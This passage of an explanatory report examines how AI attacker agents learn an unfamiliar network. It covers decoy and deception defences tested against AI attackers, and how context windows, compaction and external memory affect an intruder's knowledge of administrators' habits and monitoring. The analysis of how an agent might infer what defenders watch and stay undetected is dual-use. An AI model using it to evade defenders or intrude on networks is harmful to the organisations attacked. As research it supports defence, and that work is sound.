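The models had one turn each, with no tools or memory, and no penalty for marking a line. People under time pressure tend to miss a real weakness when a decoy is next to it, but the models often marked both. An agent fast enough to try both may lose little time to a decoy, though trying it can still raise an alarm.

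Results from live attacks are more mixed. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against two AI attackers on 40 web applications with known flaws. Once an attacker touched a decoy or otherwise gave itself away, the defence sent the attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of the 40 real applications without the defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies used in 2026, compromised 20 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of its 40 defended runs were valid. It often broke into the copy instead.

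In these runs the defence typically identified ARTEX in under half a minute, so nearly everything ARTEX learned afterwards was about the copy. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid runs against two versions of the defence. In five of those 30, it also called another item a decoy or trap in the same report. Opus never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so an AI attacker evidently doesn't always believe what it finds. The two systems differed in too many ways to show why their results differed.

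Placement also affects whether an attacker uses a decoy. In Ghifiardi's first test, a small model ignored every decoy because a real leaked key was easier to reach. When he replaced the leak with a planted key, a still smaller model used the planted key in 19 of 20 sessions. Removing the leak without planting a key prevented just as many thefts, so the planted key helped detect the attacker but did not visibly add protection. In another run, a legitimate agent that already held the correct key used the planted one instead and lost its access.

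Decoys can also slow agents down. Tracebit (2026), which sells them, reports that one model took an average of 31.2 minutes to reach its first objective with deception in place, compared with 4.0 without. The model still reached the objective in all ten runs. *AgentTrap* (2026) tested eight AI attack tools and found that simple decoys increased the time and tokens they used. A 27-minute delay helps a defender who responds within half an hour, but it doesn't show that decoys would make a three-week intrusion eight times longer.

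### What false information does to a learner

Trusting a decoy immediately wastes effort. A false belief can do more damage if it goes into an agent's notes, because later conclusions rest on it. ARTEX kept a database across tasks and retrieved entries from other tasks in 147 of the 176 runs that Roh and colleagues recorded. The researchers could not tell whether these entries helped or misled it. Their attacks were limited to 20 to 25 minutes, so the effect of a planted fact on notes accumulated over weeks remains untested.

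Longer observation may not correct the error, because the calculation about exceptions assumes that the observer is watching the real finance department. In a copy where nobody does real work, 20 or 200 days can pass without an exception. The bound still shrinks as it would on the real network, so the learner becomes more confident but no more accurate.

Distrust also hinders attackers, as it did the red-teamers who hunted for non-existent decoys. According to hrbrmstr, Tracebit repeated the Tularosa study with AI attackers and found that just telling them about possible decoys sharply reduced their success. The Horizon3.ai study found no such benefit from a warning, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

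### What AI speed could shorten

AI could speed up learning a network's naming conventions the most, because a model can infer them from a list of machines in minutes and they change slowly outside mergers and migrations. The time saved may be small, though, since the documented intrusions give little sign that decoding names took long.

How quickly an agent can learn administrators' habits and business processes depends on the records it can read. With two years of tickets, mail and calendars, it could learn in a day what would otherwise take months to observe. An agent that arrives on the third of the month and finds no records has to wait for the monthly closing to see how it works, and it will learn about unrecorded exceptions only when they happen.

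AI speed helps least with learning what the defenders monitor. An agent can read the diagrams quickly, and if it can get into the defenders' messages, as Scattered Spider did, it can follow their discussions as they happen. But if the defenders have never discussed what they would do about a particular action, the intruder can find out only by trying it, and may get caught.

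## Keeping everything in the context window

The simplest way for an agent to remember a network is to keep every file it opens and every reply it gets in the context window. The model rereads this whole history before each action, so the agent doesn't have to decide in advance which machine names or timestamps will matter. But three weeks of work can fill the window many times over, and models tend to use the text less effectively as the window fills.

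### How text in the context changes the next action

Before each action, the harness combines the agent's instructions, the history so far and the latest result, and splits this text into tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list with information from the tokens before it.

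Attention works like a weighted average. From the current token the model computes a query q, and from each token j that it can draw on it computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. All three are lists of numbers. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share aⱼ of that token's value in the result:

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

result = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key lists, and the shares add up to 1. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the model has written a complete action.

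Suppose the hospital's handbook is in the context, including the line about a final T in a server's name marking a training copy. When the agent finds a server whose name ends in T, attention can draw on that line, and the model is more likely to skip the server. Without the handbook, the same model might treat the training copy's invented patients as real.

The model's weights don't change while the agent works, so if the harness clears the context, the model's next output will be the same as if the agent had never seen the network.

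### How a model picks up a naming pattern

In-context learning can do more than look up a written rule. Suppose the context describes three machines. LDS-RAD-PRT-02 is a radiology printer in Leeds, LDS-PHA-WKS-11 is a pharmacy workstation in Leeds, and YRK-RAD-WKS-04 is a radiology workstation in York. The agent then encounters YRK-PHA-PRT-01, which the context doesn't describe.

As the model writes a description, attention can draw on a different line for each part of the name. The first machine links PRT to printers, the second links PHA to pharmacy, and the third links YRK to York. The model can combine these into "pharmacy printer in York". Training also helps, because the model has seen many lists in which similar labels have similar meanings, and it can guess that PHA is short for pharmacy.

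How a model does this internally is still partly hypothetical. Letta, a company that builds agents with memory, cites research suggesting that as models read, they approximate gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. If so, the model makes something like a weight adjustment that lasts only as long as the context.

Three machine names aren't enough to tell whether the final number counts machines or gives the floor, and a model may pick one reading and apply it with confidence. More names would usually settle it, and a full list fits easily in the context window. If each name takes about ten tokens, a list of all 4,000 machines in a company takes 40,000 tokens, or 4% of a million-token window.

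### How accuracy falls as the window fills

In November 2026, the newest leading models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba all had context windows of about a million tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1.05 million tokens, but the history has to fit within the 922,000-token input limit listed in TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

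A model doesn't necessarily use a long context well just because it fits in the window. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), which tested five models on four tasks, reports that accuracy can fall as the input gets longer, even when the model can retrieve all the relevant information and the input contains no distractions. Shortening the context reduced the loss.

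One possible reason is that the shares in the attention formula have to add up to 1. If one relevant token's score, q·kⱼ/√d, is 10 points higher than every other token's, it gets e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 10,000), or about 69%, of the attention among 10,000 other tokens. Among a million, it gets about 2%. Real models run many attention calculations in parallel and can learn larger score differences, so this example doesn't predict their accuracy.

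How well a model uses a fact also depends on where the fact is in the context. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers. All three made the least use of evidence near the middle of the context. On one set of tasks, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but fell to 74.5% at around 20,000 tokens, which would fill 2% of a modern context window.

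Longer contexts can also lead models to make more things up. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the median model's score was 10.4 percentage points lower at the longer length. Most models also invented answers about things that weren't in the documents more often. GLM 4.5 Air did so 3.4% of the time at the shorter length and 12.4% at the longer one. An agent with the same fault might describe the role of a server that doesn't exist. One model's score didn't fall, so the decline isn't inevitable.

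These tests used question answering or fixed choices, but agents have shown the same pattern. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), agents worked in environments whose descriptions the researchers could lengthen. Most models completed over 70% of tasks at 8,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96%. Average accuracy dropped quickly as the descriptions grew, though the leading commercial models were two to three times as accurate as the open-source ones in the longer settings.

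Newer models perform much better at full length. On a test of finding information hidden in a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and the earlier Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over 256,000 to a million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. The developers published these scores themselves at launch. The independent tests used older models or much shorter contexts, so they don't measure how much the newest models still decline at full length.

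### One stated fact and many scattered ones

A high score on a test of finding hidden information shows that a model can answer a question such as "Which server holds the payroll?" when a line in the context gives the answer. The word "payroll" in the question helps attention find that line. Much of what an intruder needs to learn about a network isn't stated in any single line.

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) tests these abilities separately. Some questions need one fact, such as the country where a tool was created, and others need a chain of facts, such as where a certain person's spouse died. The paper also tests whether an agent can learn from labelled examples to sort sentences into as many as 151 categories, whether it can understand a whole novel, and whether it prefers a newer fact to an older one that contradicts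 it. None of the methods tested mastered all of these abilities.

A model that has to connect a chain of facts fails if it misses any one of them. If it uses each fact correctly with probability 0.9 and errors are independent, it gets a chain of five right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Missing a few facts matters less when the model is looking for a habit. If it overlooks six of an administrator's forty timestamps, it can still see that the other 34 fall on Thursdays.

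A model may have all forty timestamps in its context window and never compare them, because nothing in its current task prompts it to look for a Thursday habit. GraphWalks doesn't test whether a model would notice such a habit unprompted, since the test specifies which links to follow. Unless an operator thinks to ask about the habit, the agent has to think of checking for it while the timestamps are still in the window.

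### A token budget for three weeks

How long text stays in the context window depends on how fast the agent takes in more. An agent that performs 1,000 actions a day, each adding 2,000 new tokens, takes in 2 million tokens a day and 42 million in 21 days. A window of a million tokens holds about 2.4% of this record, which is the last half day of work.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. An agent that took in fewer than about 47,000 tokens a day could keep all three weeks in the window, and an intruder trying not to be noticed might well work that slowly. But such an agent would give up much of its advantage in reading. Two years of support tickets, at 50 per working day and 300 tokens each, come to 7.5 million tokens, more than seven full windows.

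### What compaction loses

When the history gets too long, the harness compacts it. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) defines the rule formally. In slightly simplified notation, let x be the current context with the latest action and its result added, |x| its length in tokens, B the budget and C the step that shortens it:

next context = x if |x| ≤ B

next context = C(x; B) if |x| > B

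*Slipstream* (2026) explains that agents often compact their context well before the window fills, to avoid "context rot", the decline in accuracy as the context gets longer. In the version that *CompactionRL* (2026) describes, the model writes a summary, and the new context consists of this summary and a short stretch of the most recent history, kept word for word. The next compaction summarises that summary along with whatever has happened since.

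With a million-token window, the 42-million-token record requires about 41 compactions. If each one keeps a given detail with probability 0.95, a detail from the first half day survives them all with probability 0.95⁴¹, or about 12%. Later details go through fewer compactions, so if details are spread evenly over the three weeks, about 42% of them remain at the end. The table shows how the 12% figure changes with the budget, the length at which the harness compacts.

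| Budget in tokens | Share of the record it holds | Compactions in 21 days | Chance that a detail from the start survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1.2% | 83 | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 2.4% | 41 | 12% |
| 10 million | 24% | 4 | 81% |

The 0.95 is invented, and it can't apply to everything in the window. A 20,000-token summary is 2% as long as a million-token history, so the first summary has to leave out most details. The calculation makes sense only for details that the model would usually keep.

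The multiplication also wrongly assumes that the losses are independent. If the model considers a detail important enough to include in the first summary, it will probably keep it in later ones, because it follows similar instructions each time. If the first compaction keeps a detail with probability 0.6 and each later one with probability 0.99, about 40% of such details survive all 41. Important details may survive more often, because the instructions in *CompactionRL* ask the model to preserve the information it needs to continue. Later compactions can't restore a detail that the first one left out. Losses can also come in groups, for example when one sentence about a server replaces everything the agent had read about it.

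Summaries can also introduce errors. An agent that has seen no response to an alert might write "alerts apparently unanswered" in one summary and "nobody monitors alerts" in the next. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes checking whether each entry comes from something the agent observed or from memory it had already accepted, and removing reasoning supported by neither. This could stop some guesses from being recorded as facts. It wouldn't catch false information from a decoy, because the agent did observe it, or an error that an earlier check had missed.

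How much compaction damages the work depends on the task. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took long tasks that agents had completed successfully, compacted the history at different points, and tested whether the agent could still finish. When compaction came later, agents did worse on search tasks and better on coding tasks. One plausible reason is that coding results are saved in the code, which the agent can reopen, while search results may exist only in the history. Learning a network resembles both, because the agent can reopen a configuration file but can't go back and observe last Thursday's activity.

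*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that summaries of longer contexts varied more in length and content, which made the losses hard to predict. Compaction can also remove what the agent has only just learned, so that it has to find it again. Reopening files only takes extra time for a programmer's assistant, but an intruder also risks detection.

Compaction may improve because developers now train models to do it. This training is difficult, according to *RECAP* (2026), because it is hard to judge any single summary by whether a long task eventually succeeds or fails. The paper's method therefore also rewards each summary for its own effect.

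### Re-reading and what it costs

An agent that keeps its history in context processes far more text than it collects. In the example, a window fills after 500 actions of 2,000 tokens each. The first action requires the model to read 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and the last a million. The total is:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) = 2,000 × 500 × 501 / 2 ≈ 250 million tokens

The agent has read 250 million tokens to take in one million new ones. If it starts each new window nearly empty, it will have read about 10.5 billion tokens after three weeks, of which 42 million were new. Even 42 million overstates what it learned, since thousands of log lines may support a single fact, such as when one administrator works. A real campaign's token total is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it was re-reading.

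Caching makes this re-reading much cheaper. The provider keeps the results of its calculations for the unchanged beginning of the context, so the model only has to process the new part from scratch. TecAdmin lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. At those prices, filling the window once costs about $2,000 without caching and $58 with it. Three weeks would cost about $84,000 without caching and $2,400 with it. These figures exclude the model's output and any charge for writing to the cache.

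Prices differ between providers and are changing quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra also costs $8 per million input tokens, but TrustList reports that the input and cache rates double for requests above 272,000 tokens. Its cached tokens cost 60% less than those of GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

A cache expires, and it helps only while the beginning of the context stays the same. TrustList gives storage times of 30 minutes or 12 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent that waits five days for the monthly closing has to pay for one full reading when it resumes, but that costs $8 for a million tokens at Fable 5.2's price. Compaction rewrites the history, so the model has to process the new summary from scratch too. Caching makes a full window affordable for an ordinary criminal group, but it doesn't improve accuracy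 or increase how much the window can hold.

### Recent evidence and early clues

The context window works best when everything relevant arrives close together. An agent that reads a configuration file, the log it refers to and a ticket about the same fault within an hour has the exact text of all three in its window, and can compare details that a summary would have left out. A list of machine names is also kept word for word. An agent may need no other memory for this kind of work.

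Summarizing works worst for small clues that become important only later. Suppose that on day two the agent reads several hundred calendar entries, one of which shows that the file servers' administrator will be at a conference in the third week. The entry looks unimportant, so the summary omits it. *Slipstream* raises this objection to older methods that delete text by age or type, because seemingly incidental information may turn out to be necessary. A model writing a summary can take meaning into account, but it still has to judge on day two what will matter on day 18.

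On Thursday of that week, no updates appear. If the calendar entry were still in its context window, the agent could explain this at once. Otherwise, it might conclude that the schedule has changed, or that someone has noticed the intrusion and stopped routine work. It could open the calendar again if it still had access, or search a copy of its full history if the harness had saved one outside the window. But it would first have to suspect that the answer was there, and its summary no longer mentions the entry.

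## Keeping notes outside the model and retrieving them

If the agent had copied the conference entry into a file on day two, the entry would still be intact on day 18. Disk space costs almost nothing, and a file doesn't get shorter when the context window fills. But the agent or its harness has to decide that the entry is worth copying, correct it if the administrator cancels her trip, and return it to the model's context on the Thursday when no updates appear.

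### Writing, maintaining and reading

Du, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *IFCMemoryBench*, describe this cycle formally for assistants that answer questions about building designs. In slightly simplified notation, Mᵢ is the memory after session i, Sᵢ is the record of that session, M is the memory when a question arrives, and q₁ to qₙ are the agent's searches:

Mᵢ = ingest(Mᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ)

R = retrieve(q₁, M) ∪ … ∪ retrieve(qₙ, M)

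answer = model(question, R, live data)

The first line covers both writing and maintenance. The memory system compares the new session with what it already holds, then adds, merges, overwrites or discards entries. A simpler design saves everything and never edits it, which loses nothing but leaves duplicates and contradictions for the search to handle. R is everything the searches return, and the model receives only R, not the rest of M.

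Designs differ in which component makes these decisions. A coding assistant may decide mid-task to add a line to its notes file. In other systems, the harness saves each session when it ends, or has a second model extract the facts from it. When the agent reads its notes, the memory system determines what a search returns, while the agent usually chooses how many searches to run and how to word them.

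### Files, similarity search and graphs

The simplest memory is a folder of text files that the agent opens and edits. A file about the payroll server can hold its name, owner and backup times, so the agent gets them all by opening one file. But the agent has to know which file to open, and a very long file brings back the problems of a full context window.

Similarity search doesn't require the agent to know where an entry is. A separate model turns each entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the search text. The system then compares the search q with each entry m by cosine similarity:

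cos(q, m) = (q·m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q·m multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares in q. The system returns the k entries with the highest scores, known as the top k. Real lists are long (*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) uses 3,072 numbers per entry), but this example uses two numbers. If the search is (3, 4), an entry at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96. An entry at (0, 5) scores 0.8, and one at (4, −3) scores 0. With k = 2, the model receives the first two entries but not the third.

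Searching by meaning can match "the invoice export crashes" with an old ticket titled "billing download fails", although they share no words. It is less reliable for labels such as LDS-RAD-PRT-02 and LDS-RAD-PRT-03, which may get almost the same numbers. Keyword search handles labels better, so *Agent Zero Memory* runs both searches and merges the rankings. Each search gives an entry a score of 1/(60 + rank), and the two scores are added. An entry ranked third in both searches gets 0.0317, slightly more than the 0.0307 for an entry ranked first in one and tenth in the other.

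A graph stores facts as links between people, machines and events. One link might record that the administrator maintains the file servers, and another that she will be at a conference in the third week. The agent can follow these links from the file servers to the conference, even though a note about a missing server update and a calendar entry have little in common as texts. *AgentMemBench* (2026) describes graphs as good for answering questions about relations, such as whom Alice met in the third session. It also notes that the software that extracts names and relations makes mistakes, and that following links can be too slow for some uses.

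### Getting every fact at once

Suppose an IT department's assistant has to choose an evening for updating the payroll server. It needs to know which machine runs payroll, who looks after it, when the month-end closing falls, when the backup runs, who approves changes, and who stands in for that person in August. If it retrieves each fact with probability 0.9, and the six are independent, the chance of getting all of them is:

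0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

The assistant would lack at least one of the six in nearly half of such decisions. To have all six 90% of the time, it would need to retrieve each one with a probability of about 0.983.

Assuming that each fact is retrieved independently is probably too pessimistic. If all six facts are on one page, a search finds all of them or none, and the chance of finding them all is close to 90%, which is a good reason to organise notes by task. A second, differently worded search for each fact would also help. If it had a 90% chance of finding what the first search missed, the chance of retrieving each fact would rise to 99%, and the chance of retrieving all six would be 94%. But both searches are likely to miss a badly worded entry, and an assistant with no mention of the August arrangement in its context won't search for it at all.

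### Clues that never reach the notes

A memory system can lose a fact before any search begins. Du and colleagues scattered facts about a building over 25 to 40 earlier conversations, as specifications mentioned in passing or as corrections to the assistant. The assistant later had to combine these facts with the building's digital model. With the best memory system, it answered 32.4% of the 143 tasks correctly. Accuracy stayed below 60% even when the researchers passed on only the messages that contained lasting facts, or gave the final question to a stronger model.

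The systems often retrieved something on the right topic, but they had stored it in fragments. A note that the client changed the glazing is of little use if it leaves out which windows. *CUE-Mem* (2026) found similar losses with facts that conversations only hint at, especially minor details and cues that recur over time. People who read the full histories as text scored about 83 on both stated and hinted facts, so the hints were clear enough to use.

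An administrator's Thursday habit is a recurring cue that an agent can miss when taking notes, because none of the forty timestamps that reveal it is worth a note by itself. If the agent saves the complete logs, it doesn't have to choose what to record, and it will miss the habit only if it never looks for it.

### Entries that nothing prompts the agent to seek

Suppose a user tells an assistant about a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither message mentions this, so a search for macarons is unlikely to return the allergy. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) built 125 tasks around such unstated connections and used them to test six memory systems. The systems used similarity search, graphs, or an agent that ran its own searches.

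The systems recalled the stored fact up to 100% of the time when asked about it directly. They applied it in at most 14.4% of tasks when it mattered but the question didn't hint at it. The same model got 84% right when the fact was placed in its context, so it usually had the background knowledge it needed, such as knowledge about almond flour. In most failed cases, the fact never reached the model. Even the best of the six systems delivered it in only 12% of tasks.

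The researchers made these cases deliberately hard, discarding 700 of their first 1,000 candidates because the fact resembled the question too closely, so the 14.4% rate is a poor guide to everyday requests. Training can also make the search less literal. *Madeleine* (2026) reports that two ordinary search models missed 33% to 43% of the relevant memories when the connection was a person's goals or values, and 11% to 13% when it was cause and effect. A search model trained for such associations missed 20% to 24% of the goal and value memories.

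The conference entry may be an easier case than the macaron, because the agent can store who runs the file servers, the fact that links the entry to the missing updates. A graph helps if it contains that link. The link between macarons and almonds is general knowledge, which the model has but the store usually lacks.

Li and colleagues recovered much of the loss by keeping a profile of the user permanently in context, which raised the score to 68.8%. An agent on a network could similarly keep a page of important facts in context, such as the naming rule, the update schedule and the date of the closing. It would still have to choose which of its thousands of entries to put on the page.

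### Outdated entries

When the payroll server gets a new owner, the agent may end up with two notes that name different people. Dating the notes may not solve this, as *StaleBench* (2026) shows with the example of a cyclist who changes teams. If the system sorts its search results by date, the new team comes first, but the old one is still in the context, and the model can pick either. Deleting the old entry works only if the system recognises that both entries describe the same fact, which is harder when one note gives a person's full name and the other an initial.

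Hu and colleagues numbered the facts in their test and told the agents that a higher number meant a newer fact. On questions that required several updated facts in a row, no system got more than 28% right, and no system that relied on retrieval got more than 7%. A reasoning model, o4-mini, scored 80% when the whole text was only 6,000 tokens long, so the numbering rule itself was not too hard for a model to follow, but its score fell to 14% at 32,000 tokens.

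An agent may also know that an entry is out of date and use it anyway. *STALE* (2026), which covers 400 such conflicts, found that models that recognised an outdated memory didn't always apply the new fact, and that they were easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact was still true. If a colleague asks which folder on the old server holds the invoices, the assistant may name a folder instead of mentioning that the invoices have moved. Models had particular difficulty when one change made many entries false at once, as a migration does.

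Checking a live source before acting protects against outdated notes only if the agent trusts the live source over its notes. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tests this with tasks such as booking a room. The office calendar always shows the correct room, but the agent's stored memory sometimes lists a different one. An agent that follows the memory does worse than one with no memory.

### Guesses that become facts

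An agent that writes down a guess may later treat it as established. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify a researcher from a series of clues. The agent answered Barack Obama after the first clue, which was only that the person had taken a first degree at one university and later degrees at another. A great many people fit that description.

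The second step was to check whether this person had got to name a location. The agent searched for Obama and found a street named after him, not a location he had named, but treated this as close enough to continue. Later clues included a scientific paper whose co-author had won an award related to geobiology, and the full question referred to a woman. The agent still answered Obama, with 95% confidence.

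Each check started from the stored name, so the agent looked for evidence about Obama and not for other candidates. Labelling the name "first guess, fits one clue" might have prevented this. *Agent Zero Memory* stores the origin of each entry with it, which at least lets the model distinguish what it read from what it concluded. An agent on a network could make the same mistake if it guessed from one quiet evening that nobody reads the alerts.

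### MemoryArena and linked sessions

The Obama example comes from MemoryArena, a benchmark that He and colleagues released in February 2026. Each of its 701 tasks is a series of linked sessions, averaging about seven, in which later steps depend on earlier results. In one type of task, the agent buys six products that have to work together. In another, it plans a trip for a group that gains a member each session, with requests such as dinner at the same place as Rebecca. In the others, the agent does a web search that gains conditions one at a time, or works through the successive results of a mathematics or physics paper.

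The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The agent in every test was the same small OpenAI model, which appears in the paper as both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1-mini. Mem0 and Letta are memory products.

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Maths | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| Keyword search | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 | 17 |
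| Similarity search | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| GraphRAG (graph) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 23 | 60 | 17 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 0 | 0 | 15 | 19 | 25 | 12 |
| Letta | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 | 14 |

External memory helped most clearly in web search, where a single session can exceed 120,000 tokens. Elsewhere it made little difference or did harm, although agents with memory score close to the maximum on older tests that only ask them to recall a conversation. There are only 20 physics tasks, so a ten-point gap there is a difference of two tasks.

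Part of the reason is that a recall test names the fact to be retrieved, while an agent doing a task may have to work out which fact it needs. One shopping agent had already bought a compact soundbar and needed a wall mount. The rules said that compact soundbars don't go with low-profile mounts, but the agent's keyword search didn't return the word "compact", and it bought a low-profile mount. The same model chose correctly when it had the full history in context.

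Better retrieval would not have fixed most of the failures. The researchers also gave the agent the correct results of all earlier sessions, with short descriptions of how to reach them. Success in maths rose from 26% to 42%, but web search reached only about 11%, travel 5% and shopping 3%. In the travel tasks, agents with the full history met 48% of the requests that depended on no earlier choice, but 15% of those at the end of a chain of four. These figures include only cases where the earlier choices were right, so the decline came from reasoning badly with the available information, not from inherited errors.

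A few errors can also make a long plan fail. With the full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 89% of the travel requirements on average but didn't complete any group's trip. With similarity search, it satisfied 42%. An intruder's plan may tolerate more errors than a travel plan in which every meal has to be right, but posing as a bank clerk for a month probably allows few.

### Which kind of memory works best

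MemoryAgentBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, scores four abilities separately. These are average scores out of 100 with GPT-4o-mini, an older model:

| Memory | Finding facts | Learning from examples | Long-range understanding | Replacing outdated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 128,000 tokens in context | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 |
| Keyword search | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 |
| Similarity search | 54.6 | 44.3 | 37.3 | 16.0 |
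| HippoRAG-v2 (graph) | 65.1 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 29.5 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 |

Searching works well when one passage contains the answer and poorly when the answer depends on the whole text. Its lead in finding facts may also come from the small context window. The texts for those questions averaged 197,000 to 534,000 tokens, depending on the dataset, so the oldest parts dropped out of the window. GPT-5-mini, with a 400,000-token window and no external memory, scored 74.4 at finding facts, higher than any of the retrieval systems.

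This pattern is awkward for someone learning a network. Finding out who owns the payroll server takes a single fact, but working out a naming rule requires learning from examples, and noticing a habit requires seeing many records at once. If there are forty timestamps for an administrator, a search that returns the ten best matches shows the agent only ten of them. An agent that can run code could count all forty in a saved log, if it thinks to do so.

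*Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested 11 kinds of memory on three small open models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and none was best in every case. With the 32-billion model, a graph scored 0.68 on questions about long conversations, compared with 0.58 for plain similarity search. But the graph took 29 seconds per question, while similarity search took under three. Building the graph for a longer set of conversations took about 16 hours.

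On simulated household tasks, that model did best with short strategies distilled from earlier attempts. These raised its success rate from 22.4% without memory to 32.1%, while keyword search slightly lowered it. The other two models did best with different kinds of memory.

Retrieving more entries improved answers to questions but made actions worse. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of retrieved strategies from one to five, success on the household tasks fell by about seven points. They suggest that retrieved text draws the model's attention away from its current situation, and measurements inside the smallest model are consistent with this explanation. Larger models may be less affected, so the result might not apply to the systems a well-funded intruder would use.

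*MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the other comparison from that month, comes from employees of the company that makes MemoryLake. The tests also used GPT-5-mini. MemoryLake keeps confirmed conclusions readily available and searches for supporting evidence when needed. It completed 12 of 20 physics tasks, compared with nine for the full history, and nine of 40 maths tasks, compared with eight for Mem0. The paper reports no test of whether these differences exceed chance. On the travel tasks, the full history satisfied 53% of requirements and MemoryLake 43%, which suggests that organised notes lose details that a verbatim record keeps.

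A simple size limit also caused failures in the study. Mem0 rejected any entry above 100,000 tokens, and some search transcripts were longer than that. Each rejection ended the task, so the agent never reached the last question in any of the 20 web searches. After Zhan and colleagues shortened the entries, it reached the last question in all 20 and answered three correctly.

### Notes and handovers in human teams

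Human intruders also work from notes. The Carbanak group named its recordings after the program in use so that it could find the useful ones, and Joyce's staff began a return visit with the old list of weaknesses. Neither team had to rely on one person's memory, and a new member could have started from the same files.

Notes work well for recording exact details and unfinished tasks. A nurse going off shift writes down doses, times and which test results haven't arrived. An engineer on call records that she restarted the billing service at 2:10. She may not record that she tried two other things first, that she suspects the database, or that the one colleague who understands the database ignores messages but answers his phone. The engineer who takes over can call her to ask about anything the notes leave out.

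An agent starting a new session can't question the agent that ran the earlier one. It may have a complete transcript of everything it did, which few human teams keep, but it has to know what to look for there. People remember things without deciding to search for them. An engineer who knows that a colleague is at a conference will probably think of it when the updates don't appear, even if she can't say when she learned it. If a human operator directs the agent, the operator can retain some of this knowledge and may, for example, mention the conference.

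## What controlled tests show about learning an unfamiliar environment

To find out how much an agent has learned from its time on a network, researchers have to run the same agent with and without that experience. An agent that does well after three weeks may have been able to do the same work on the first day. Tests such as MemoryArena compare memory systems with one another, so their results don't show whether the experience helped.

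*Continual Learning Bench*, or CL-Bench, makes this comparison on six tasks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the company Snorkel AI released it in June 2026. Two or three specialists per task had checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help. The task most like learning a network requires an agent to work out how somebody else organised a database.

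### Forty questions about an unfamiliar database

The database holds Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments, and the agent answers 40 questions about it, such as how many verified purchases the electronics data contain. Nobody tells the agent how the database works. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question, and it earns more if it needs fewer:

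reward = 1 − (exploratory queries used / 15), if the answer is correct

reward = 0, if the answer is wrong or the agent runs out of queries

A correct answer after three queries therefore earns 0.8.

The researchers made the ten tables confusing in the ways old databases often are. The electronics tables are labeled "g2", and a column called "vrf" marks verified purchases. Electronics prices are in cents and the others in dollars, so an agent that assumes one format throughout will misread some prices by a factor of 100. Some product groups lack a table that the others have. One column holds an outdated average rating and is mostly empty. An agent that remembers all this can answer the question about verified purchases with a single query, while an agent starting fresh needs two or three queries to rediscover it.

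After question 20, the researchers migrate the database. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old price column remains. The dates of instrument reviews move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old timestamps disappear. One table is marked as a legacy version and loses some of its rows, and a new table replaces it.

An agent may notice some of these changes quickly because a query fails or returns blanks. The old price column is more dangerous because queries to it still work and return plausible but outdated numbers. It resembles the old server left running after a company has moved its data elsewhere.

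### Measuring the gain

Some questions are harder than others, and some models are better at databases before they have learned anything about this one. To allow for both, the researchers work out each system's gain on the same questions and divide it by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with experience − average without) / (maximum − average without)

Suppose an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0:

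(0.55 − 0.40) / (1.0 − 0.40) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%

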